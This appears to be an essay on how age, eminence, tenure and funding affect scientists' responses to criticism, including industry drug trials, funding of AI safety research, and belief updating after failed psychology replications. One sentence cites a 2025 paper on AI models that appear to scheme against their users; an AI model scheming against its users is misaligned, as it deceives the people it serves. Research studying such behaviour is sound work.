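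Deterrence is a reasonable reading of those figures, but nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. A very productive star may simply leave more unanswered questions behind. Outsiders may also have worked on something else because they thought the star would probably solve the problem first, rather than because they feared giving offence. The team caution that these comparisons between more and less eminent stars show correlations, not causes.

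Colleagues who outlive the star may do more than the star did to keep outsiders out. Among the more eminent stars, the team compared those whose collaborators had often served on NIH panels with those whose collaborators had not. After the star's death, outsiders' output rose by about 14 per cent where collaborators had served less often. It did not rise where they had served more often, though that estimate rests on few subfields and is imprecise. Entry by outsiders also seemed weaker in subfields where researchers mostly worked with one another or shared a narrow set of ideas, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

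This study shows that some criticism and new approaches may never reach a famous researcher because the people who could supply them work elsewhere. It measures who enters a subfield after that researcher dies, so it can't show that old scientists refuse to change their minds, though people often cite it as proof of that. Herskowitz might have welcomed a newcomer's criticism, or might have been right to reject it.

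The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young. It was small and uncertain in the subfields of those who died old. If ageing minds were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite, so eminence seems to matter more here than age.

The study also does not show that fields would be better off without their stars. In a 2018 version, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long", but thought it quite unlikely that they did more harm than good. The published paper adds that keeping newcomers out may help a young field build on shared methods. The results may not apply to fields that depend on expensive equipment, where the people who control it have an advantage in choosing their successors.

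### Do older scientists use fewer new ideas?

Researchers may neglect new ideas without rejecting them, simply by continuing to use old ones. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more senior last author were especially likely to do so. Nature News (2015), covering an earlier version of the study, reported that senior scientists published more often on fashionable topics when they were supervising someone younger.

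Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, found that young innovators' ideas did best among people close to them in the network of scientists, who were often young and open to new ideas themselves. Among more distant scientists, ideas from mid-career scientists did best because these scientists had more central positions in the network. A young critic may therefore persuade close colleagues quickly but still need a better-connected ally to reach the rest of the field.

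The largest study of ageing and creativity appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans followed 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. According to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), they counted a scientist's age from the first publication and measured two kinds of creativity. These were disruption, which Yang had used to study topic switching, and novelty, which is high when a paper combines previously unconnected areas of research. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive.

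The papers that scientists cited also got older, by about one month on average for each year of their career, which the team call the nostalgia effect. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cited most often over a lifetime had typically come out two years before the scientist's own first publication.

Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The published figures show a milder effect, with the average age of the work a scientist cites rising by one month a year, or three years over a 36-year career. That is a real change, but it falls well short of immunity, and a longer memory could explain some of it. Many older scientists are also still working on problems that older papers opened up, which gives them a reason other than stubbornness to cite those papers.

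Peer review provides some evidence that established researchers resist new ideas. Cui and colleagues compared early drafts of papers with the published versions and found that older reviewers pushed authors towards older references. However, a reviewer who asks for a missing classic may be defending an outdated approach or correcting an author's ignorance, and the reference list looks the same in both cases.

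Other evidence suggests that reviewers are fairly tolerant of new ideas. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, reviewers did not substantially disfavour the more novel papers, and editors often preferred them. If reviewers wanted to protect their own ideas from competition, we would expect them to rate novel work lower. However, competitions for research funding do tend to select against novelty, according to the same article. Reviewers might also welcome an unusual combination of ideas but object to an attack on their own work, and a general measure of novelty would not detect that difference.

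*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also questions what the usual disruption index measures, arguing that it may mostly identify work that generalises existing ideas rather than work that founds a new way of thinking. Several related measures still fell with career age, so the decline is not just an artefact of one formula. But the disruption measures fell the most, so studies that rely on them may exaggerate how much originality scientists lose.

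### Scientists who keep moving

Averages over millions of careers can hide large differences between people. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, looked at whether scientists who keep entering new fields age differently from those who stay put. Counting fields would not have been enough, because anyone who publishes more papers will tend to touch more fields. Instead, they measured how quickly the number of fields, F, grows with the number of papers, N:

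F ∼ N^β

A high β means a scientist keeps moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23. If both had started with one paper in one field, the formula would put Simon in about 28 fields after 100 papers and Abbiendi in about three.

Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, disruptive work became less common with age in every group. But generalists, the quarter with the highest β, started from a higher level and stayed above specialists, the quarter with the lowest. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to produce a highly disruptive paper as specialists were at the beginning of theirs. Generalists' favourite references also tended to be more recent, which suggests they were less attached to what they had learned in training.

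Lin and colleagues did not test what happens when a specialist starts to move between fields, so their findings do not show that moving keeps researchers open to new ideas. Curious people may simply move more and also write more original papers. The generalists also published substantially fewer papers each year. Across ten disciplines, they made up a shrinking share of new scientists over the twentieth century, and scientists tended to resemble their doctoral supervisors in how widely they moved between fields. A specialist's students may therefore learn a narrow style of work before they have any stake in a particular theory.

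### What researchers do with tenure

Many older scientists have permanent jobs, which their younger colleagues lack. If job insecurity keeps researchers on approved paths, their work should change when they get tenure. Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Tenure and research trajectories*, using the records of more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines.

Academics' output rose as the tenure decision approached and peaked just before it. Afterwards, it stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell in others such as mathematics and sociology. Tenured researchers also produced more novel work and fewer highly cited papers. Among people at the same career age who had received tenure in different years, the changes followed the date of tenure, which suggests that they were not just an effect of getting older.

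This is better evidence for the value of job security than the plate tectonics case, because it follows the same people before and after their position changes. The loss of highly cited papers also resembles the pivot penalty, and a researcher with a permanent job can survive it. But universities award tenure to people who have done well on their existing path, not at random, and those people choose what to do with their freedom. Some will act on a critique they had privately accepted, while others will pursue an idea that every critic thinks is hopeless.

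Tenure also protects researchers who want to ignore criticism. A department can't easily dismiss a tenured professor for defending a discredited theory or for attacking a popular one. Tripodi and colleagues measured whether the work was novel, not whether it responded to objections, so their results can't show whether professors more often use tenure to ignore criticism or to challenge popular theories.

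### Age, eminence and job security

Age, eminence and job security often go together, but they seem to have different effects. Much of the popular belief in Planck's principle comes from treating them as one thing. Older researchers tend to read older work and publish fewer disruptive papers, but age is a poor predictor of whether someone will accept a well-supported theory. Eminence seems to change how other people behave, by discouraging outsiders from entering an eminent researcher's field. Job security makes it safer for researchers to take risks, including agreeing with a critic.

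A famous researcher of 45 may therefore hear less criticism than an obscure professor of 65, and may also have more to lose by acting on it. Someone with both fame and job security can still change course, as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio did when he turned to AI safety late in his career. A young researcher on a short contract may find a critique convincing but be unable to act on it until they get a permanent job. By then, they will have spent ten years building a reputation on the work it criticises.

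## Does depending on a funder change what researchers study and conclude?

A researcher on a short contract has to persuade a funder, such as a company, a government or a rich donor, to pay for the next one. The funder often cares how the research turns out. A funder can change what a field concludes even without changing anyone's mind, although people concerned about funding dependence usually worry that money sways researchers' opinions.

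A company that makes a blood pressure drug can influence research on it in at least three ways. It can fund research on questions whose answers would help sell the drug, which changes the field's *agenda*. The researchers it pays may read an ambiguous result as good news, which is a matter of *interpretation*. It can also support doctors who already like the drug, so that they publish more and train more students than doctors who don't, which is a form of *selection*. All three produce a literature that favours the drug, but they call for different remedies. If the cause is selection, for example, telling the funded doctors to be more careful won't help, because they may have been careful all along.

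### Which questions get asked

Alice Fabbri and colleagues collected studies of how companies influence research agendas in any field. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) summarises the 36 articles they found. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies favour work on things they can sell. Drug companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot of money. Food companies typically fund studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, which lets them market products containing those nutrients as healthy.

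These comparisons can't show that funding led anyone to change topics, since a company will pay people who already study its products. Seven other articles give better evidence of intent because they use internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These documents describe plans to promote research that would support the industries' policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The remaining ten articles covered researchers' accounts of their experience. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses, and researchers generally knew that sponsors might influence their priorities. They disagreed about how much say industry should have, and their views tended to differ by whether they accepted its money.

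Some of the same researchers also looked at studies funded by food companies. Only Coca-Cola and a Mars cocoa research centre had disclosed enough to analyse, and more than 40 per cent of the studies focused on physical activity. Journalists had already reported that Coca-Cola was trying to shift attention from sugary drinks to lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

A study of exercise and weight can be sound whoever pays for it, but checking the published papers won't reveal the research on sugary drinks that nobody paid for. Exercise scientists can therefore easily dismiss a critic who says their field is asking the wrong question, because the critic hasn't accused them of any error and they can truthfully defend every paper they have written.

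### Do sponsored studies reach different conclusions?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, examines whether industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices have different results from other studies. It covers 75 papers that compared the two groups, and was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The table gives risk ratios, where 1.27 means that a feature was 27 per cent more common among sponsored studies.

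| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this difference as moderate quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality.

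Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random allocation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks miss. It could come from the choice of comparison. A company can test its new drug against a weak dose of an old one, follow every rule and get a true answer to a question that favours its product. This is an effect on the research agenda, even though it shows up in the results. Companies may also prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case part of the difference reflects good judgement about what to test.

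The last row comes closest to isolating interpretation because it measures whether a study's conclusions match its results, whatever those results are. If the two matched in 90 of 100 studies without company sponsorship, they would match in about 75 of 100 company-sponsored ones. The estimate comes from only six papers, and the confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference. Companies carried out some of the sponsored studies themselves, and an effect on their own staff may not extend to a professor with one industry grant among several.

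### The dispute over calcium-channel blockers

Doctors had built practices and research programmes on calcium-channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, when some researchers argued in the mid-1990s that the drugs might be unsafe. Stelfox and colleagues (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, searched the English-language medical literature from March 1995 to September 1996 for articles on the dispute. They classed each article as supportive, neutral or critical of the drugs, then asked its authors about their financial relationships with drug companies. Ninety-six per cent of supportive authors had financial ties to companies that made calcium-channel blockers, compared with 60 per cent of neutral authors and 37 per cent of critical authors.

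These figures show what share of supportive, neutral and critical authors had financial ties, not how likely a doctor with ties was to support the drugs. If each group had contained 100 authors, 193 would have had ties, and 96 of those would have supported the drugs. Only four of the 107 without ties would have done so. Ties would therefore have been a strong predictor of support, but about half of the authors with ties would still have been neutral or critical.

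The survey also can't separate loyalty to one product from closeness to the drug industry in general. When Stelfox and colleagues asked about ties with any drug manufacturer, including those that made rival treatments, the figures were almost the same, at 100, 67 and 43 per cent. The survey doesn't show whether the opinion or the money came first, either. A company looking for speakers will invite doctors who already like its drug. Years of working on the drug could also give a doctor industry contacts and good reasons for confidence in it.

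Critics faced a different kind of pressure. Bruce Psaty, a University of Washington professor who had presented evidence against the drugs, found a fax in which Pfizer, one of the manufacturers, complained to the medical school's dean about the presentation. By Psaty's account, a Pfizer vice-president also phoned, angry and wanting to see the data, and a state legislator complained to another dean. Psaty remembered feeling vulnerable. A junior researcher in that position might have moved to a less controversial topic, and Stelfox's survey would then not have included them among the critical authors.

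### How selection can tilt a field

Medicine has examples of how selection might work, but researchers have measured the size of its effect less than for the other two channels. A hypothetical field of 100 researchers shows why selection could matter. Half of them favour a drug and half doubt it. A company funds 20 of the supporters, which lets each of them publish three papers a year, while everyone else publishes one. The supporters now write 90 of the field's 140 papers each year, or 64 per cent, although opinion is still evenly split. A student who counts papers will think the supporters are winning, and is more likely to find a place in one of their larger laboratories.

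Every researcher in this example is honest, and those with funding could truthfully say that the company never asked them for anything. Money hadn't influenced their views, so asking them whether it had would reveal nothing.

### What happens when chance decides who has a stake

To separate influence from selection, researchers need a setting where people don't choose their stake in a question. Industry funding isn't assigned at random, but several experiments have randomly assigned people to sides in a legal dispute. The participants showed a *self-serving bias*, a tendency to judge a question in one's own favour while sincerely trying to judge it correctly.

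In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students a case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to represent one side. All the students read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them. Students whose guesses were close earned money or points towards their course grade. Each opposing pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

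The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 higher than defendants', although both had read the same pages and stood to gain from being accurate. More than a third of these pairs failed to settle. The students had no history with either side and had been assigned their roles that day.

An earlier version of the experiment tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned their role before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes). The hypothesis was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased guess they have already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often than pairs who learned them later.

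The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this version in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, gave most of the credibility to no effect, but they still judged the replication a success. They also found that the weight participants gave to arguments for each side accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. This fits the conclusion of Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

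If something similar happens in science, it matters whether researchers read a critique before or after joining the research path being criticized. A student who reads the case against a method while choosing a doctoral topic is like the participants who read the file first, while a postdoc who reads it two years into a project is like those who already had a side. The comparison is limited because scientists have years to think and colleagues who check their work, while the participants had an afternoon. But scientists also have far more at stake than a few dollars or course points.

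Telling the students about the bias had no effect on it. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Listing the weaknesses in their own case reduced the gap between the two guesses to $4,676, and only 4 per cent of those pairs failed to settle. Researchers who say that their funding has no effect on their judgement may well be sincere, but they could still be wrong, since the students would probably also have denied being biased.

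Experience may not protect people either. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that trial lawyers and professional negotiators show similar biases. However, lawyers partly choose their clients, so an optimistic lawyer may have taken the case because it looked strong, and it is hard to rule out this kind of selection outside the laboratory.

### Company money in academic AI

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They did not test whether the recipients' work differed from that of their colleagues, so the study shows that the companies had an opportunity to influence research, but not that they did.

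Since then, more of the research has moved into the companies themselves. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Researchers began moving to industry earlier. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004.

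One reason researchers move into industry is the cost of equipment. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. Some company staff reported having little more access than academics, but the belief can draw people into industry even where it is wrong. The median salary of OpenAI's technical staff was also about five times the average computer science PhD stipend.

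Inside the companies, the need for permission to publish affects what researchers study as much as money does. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than merit, so people avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. Transformer also reports a former researcher's view that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

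Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that staying insulated had become harder. These accounts come from people who left, and a company has legitimate reasons to review papers, such as keeping trade secrets or withholding dangerous details. Still, the anonymous employee's account describes how a company can change its research agenda without rejecting any papers, because researchers learn which projects are not worth starting.

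### Who pays for AI safety research

Outside AI companies, AI safety researchers depend on a small number of donors. US federal agencies have had limited interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values, so most nonprofits turn to philanthropists who worry about advanced AI. Many of these philanthropists have ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good. The movement dominates AI safety funding, though it accounts for only a small part of the work on global health or animal welfare.

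The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024. That figure comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. It is about $100 million a year, enough to support 500 people in a field of about 1,100 if a full-time researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads. The true number must be lower, because grants also pay for computing and events. Even so, someone who works in AI safety outside a company has a good chance of depending on Coefficient Giving, through their employer or the programme that trained them.

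A much larger number sometimes used in this debate comes from Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, which reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. The outlet is hostile to the movement, and its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for the technology investment firm Founders Fund. The sum also covers all of the grantmakers' giving, including many causes besides AI, so it doesn't measure spending on AI safety.

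When a few donors supply most of a field's money, their mistakes affect the whole field. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the attraction more lightly in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

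Both remarks suggest that funding steered researchers' choice of topic. But grantmakers and researchers may have found the same arguments convincing at about the same time. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the researchers would have studied if grantmakers had not favored any topic. Hendrycks also has his own research agenda that needs funding.

Concentrated funding also makes researchers' jobs less secure. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some nonprofits lost grants that its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised them. Government money could spread the risk. A reader who replied to Transformer pointed to a £15 million programme at the UK's AI Security Institute, but added that it could pay for only half of the projects the institute had wanted to support.

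### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Some of the field's main donors were also early investors in Anthropic. They include Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money; Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Anthropic's own founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares.

This money may soon be much easier to spend. By 27 October 2026, Anthropic had filed the document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If Anthropic and OpenAI both list at prices above their latest valuations, the shares pledged to charity could be worth well over $100 billion, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions.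 Where will it go?* argues that these gifts are safer than FTX's, because Anthropic sells a real product and nobody could claw back donations from shares that employees had legitimately earned.

A pledge to give shares away reduces the donor's financial interest in the company but can give the charity one. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the effective altruism movement made AI safety a priority and its members joined AI companies that became very valuable. Their wealth now funds the movement's organisations, including some that evaluate the same companies.

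An evaluator's direct financial incentive to soften a report may be weaker than this suggests. Suppose a nonprofit gets 40 per cent of its budget from people whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares and who give in proportion to that wealth. If the share price halved, the nonprofit would lose 20 per cent of its budget. But an unfavourable test report would rarely move the price nearly that much, so softening the report would gain the nonprofit almost nothing through the share price. Offending those donors could cost it the whole 40 per cent. The larger risk is therefore that evaluators censor themselves to stay on good terms with donors, even though the donors may not want this.

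Personal ties could have the same effect. METR, which tests frontier models, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, for Anthropic, one of the companies whose risks it pays people to study. He had led the funder's research into the beliefs behind its priorities, and would help design the character of Anthropic's models. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself. Such moves also spread knowledge. An evaluator who had never worked with anyone at an AI company would be more independent, but might know less about what to test.

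### Is effective altruism too close to the industry?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Four days later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement promises to help distant strangers but increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists.

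These critics also have backers. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Coefficient Giving, supports AI Frontiers. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that relies on subscriptions and donations, and its readers are unlikely to object to an attack on rich donors.

Williams thinks that ties to the industry have made the movement too soft on AI companies, while other critics think the same money has made it too alarmist. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, in some versions to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting this story for their own purposes, though he accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk and deserve scepticism too. A list of grants and shareholdings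 can't settle which side is right, because it doesn't show whether recipients' conclusions changed, or in which direction.

People who work in AI safety had already disagreed about the broader charge of insularity before Williams's essay appeared, so having a job in the field evidently doesn't determine what someone thinks of it. One reader told Transformer that the publication's criticism was a few years out of date, since training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and researchers work in companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits with very different approaches. Another reader, who runs an AI safety programme, largely agreed with the criticism and thought the field put too much weight on fast progress within its existing assumptions.

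### Which effects has anyone measured in AI safety?

The best counter-evidence so far concerns the belief that AI is dangerous. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Alexander also says that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. If so, their belief can't have come from owning shares in those companies.

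This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products, but it is less informative about funding dependence within AI safety. An academic with no company affiliation may still have a company grant, as the Abdallas found. More importantly, someone can believe that AI is dangerous for reasons unrelated to money and still be biased about what to do about it. Believing that AI could kill everyone requires little sacrifice from an AI company's staff if they also believe that their own company should build it. Likewise, a grant recipient who is right about the danger may be wrong about whether their method reduces it.

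The amounts some funders give are public, but the evidence that this money changes what people study consists of testimony, such as the former OpenAI employee's. AI safety seems to have no studies like the 19 in Fabbri's review that compared research topics by sponsor.

The effect of funding on interpretation has had even less attention. In a 2025 paper about AI models that appear to scheme against their users, researchers warned that a small, tight-knit community might over-interpret its results because its members already feared such behaviour. They did not measure this risk of motivated reasoning, and they were more concerned with shared beliefs than with grants. Nobody appears to have sorted AI safety authors by their position on a disputed question and asked who pays them, as Stelfox and colleagues did for authors writing about blood pressure drugs.

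Funders can't support everyone, so they have to select. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors and relies on donors close to effective altruism, rose about twentyfold in three years, so its selectors have a growing influence on who enters the field. They may be choosing the most able applicants, those who already share the mentors' assumptions, or both. Comparing what successful and unsuccessful applicants believed when they applied would help show which, but no such comparison seems to be available.

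## Do researchers change their minds when their own findings fail?

A researcher with a permanent job and secure funding can still find it hard to accept that their best-known result was wrong. Psychology offers the best evidence on how such people respond, because psychologists have repeated hundreds of published experiments since about 2011. Many of these *replications* failed. In three of the largest projects, which each ran the same experiments in many laboratories, 55 per cent of 51 prominent findings held up (McDiarmid, 2021, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*).

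One failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was false. Replication Index, a researcher's blog, points out that most original effects could be real but exaggerated, and many replications would then fail to detect them. A researcher who keeps some confidence after a failed replication may therefore be reasoning well.

### How identity could bias judgement

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they try to reduce it. A psychologist who thinks of herself as careful, and then learns that her most famous experiment failed to replicate, can decide that she was careless, that careful people sometimes get things wrong, or that the other laboratory botched the replication. The last explanation lets her keep both her self-image and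 her finding.

The evidence for dissonance has weakened. In a standard test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and some are reminded that they are free to refuse. The theory predicts that those who feel free will shift their opinion more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. David Vaidis and colleagues ran this test on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and reported in 2024 that feeling free made no significant difference. Writing the essay did shift opinions compared with writing a neutral one, but without an effect of free choice, this doesn't support the usual explanation. Festinger's earlier book *When Prophecy Fails* described a group that preached harder after its predicted flood never came. Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue in 2025 that the group had sought converts before the date and gave up the belief soon after it.

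The Yale law professor Dan Kahan developed a related idea, *identity-protective cognition*. In his theory, people weigh evidence in ways that protect their standing in their group. His best-known experiment involved about 1,100 American adults, some of whom judged whether a skin cream worked. Among people who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users got better, but only 75 per cent of users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on gun bans and crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, they used their skill mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most politically divided.

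Two later studies did not support that last result. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea on a large, representative American sample in 2023, but neither team found that numerate people were more biased. People may still favour their own side, but it is hard to show from these experiments that identity is the reason. Someone who already has grounds to think that gun bans fail will examine a table that suggests they work more closely, whatever group they belong to.

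Identity could plausibly bias scientists in the same way, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has described something like this in his own thinking about AI risk. But experiments on voters and essay-writers can't show how often it happens when scientists judge scientific findings.

### What psychologists believed before and after

McDiarmid tested whether replication results change psychologists' minds. The 1,096 participants ranged from graduate students to professors. Each read summaries of up to three published social psychology experiments that other teams were about to repeat, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. A year to 18 months later, once the replications were public, they read a summary of the results and estimated both again.

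To find out how far they should have moved, McDiarmid combined each person's first estimate with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. If the person's estimate is m₁ with standard deviation s₁, and the replication's is m₂ with standard error s₂, the combined estimate is

(m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Suppose a psychologist expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.1, below which it would be trivial. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.145 around the psychologist's estimate. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Combining the two gives an estimate of 0.07, and the psychologist should now be only 27 per cent sure that the effect exceeds 0.1.

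When the psychologists' belief should have fallen, it dropped on average from 63 per cent to 28 per cent, compared with an ideal of 5 per cent. When it should have risen, it went from 68 per cent to 80 per cent, compared with an ideal of 97 per cent. They therefore made about three-fifths of the ideal change after bad news, but only two-fifths after good news. If they had mainly been protecting findings they liked, one would expect the reverse.

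The ideal figures assume that people fully trusted the replication. Many had reason not to, since a repeat in another country or on a computer may test something slightly different. But even those who gave the replication the highest ratings for quality and closeness to the original ended at 17 per cent, when the ideal was 4 per cent. They seem to have been too cautious about changing their minds in either direction.

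McDiarmid found few signs of motivated reasoning. Some participants rated the replication's methods before they knew the results, and those who had believed in an effect did not clearly become harsher about the methods after the replication failed. Participants also changed their minds slightly more than they had predicted. Those who considered themselves experts on bias did no better than others, while people who scored higher on intellectual humility changed their minds slightly more.

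Participants' personal investment in a finding mattered little. They had rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted each finding to be supported. Those who wanted it most lowered their belief more than others did, partly because they had started higher. Among people with the same starting belief, each extra point of investment left them about 2 percentage points more confident after the finding failed. Someone with a strong preference would therefore end up only 4 or 5 percentage points above someone with none. The journal version, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reached similarly reassuring conclusions, and UC Merced (2021), one author's university, presented it as a sign that behavioural scientists may be less prone to motivated reasoning than people fear.

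But wanting a finding to be true is a much weaker stake than having built a career on it. The participants were psychologists, too, and many may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open to evidence. The study shows that psychologists concede readily in an anonymous survey, which is one of the less demanding levels of uptake because they don't have to give up a grant or rewrite a lecture course.

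*How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a conference abstract, reports that 214 scientists taking part in multi-laboratory replications adjusted their beliefs too much. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the effect fell sharply, with little regard to how large an effect they had found. These scientists had volunteered to test other people's findings and had collected some of the data themselves, so they may have been readier than most researchers to accept a failure.

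### Failed findings go on being cited

Even if psychologists lower their belief in a finding by 35 points, they may keep relying on it in print. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, looked at citations of four famous effects that had failed in replications with at least 23 times as many participants as the original studies. One was the claim that holding a pen in the teeth, which forces a smile, makes cartoons seem funnier. The share of citations that endorsed it fell from 88 to 78 per cent after the replication. For a classic experiment on self-control, the share fell from 79 to 77 per cent, and only about one in five of the later articles mentioned the replication.

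Larger samples show a similar pattern:

| Study | Sample | Change in citations after failure | Later articles that mention the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 98 psychology articles | Down 5–9%, not statistically significant | Under 3% cite the replication |
| Schafmeister | 95 replications | Little evidence of any change | Not given |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science | No significant change | 12% |
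| Clark and colleagues | 228 psychology papers that failed | Down 14% | Not measured |

The first two studies, *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) and *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021), drew on the same large replication project. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021) that papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. The gap existed before anyone had repeated the experiments, so the failures can't have caused it. The most likely reason is that surprising claims attract attention and are also more often wrong. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted well which papers would fail, so some experts privately had doubts long before there was public evidence.

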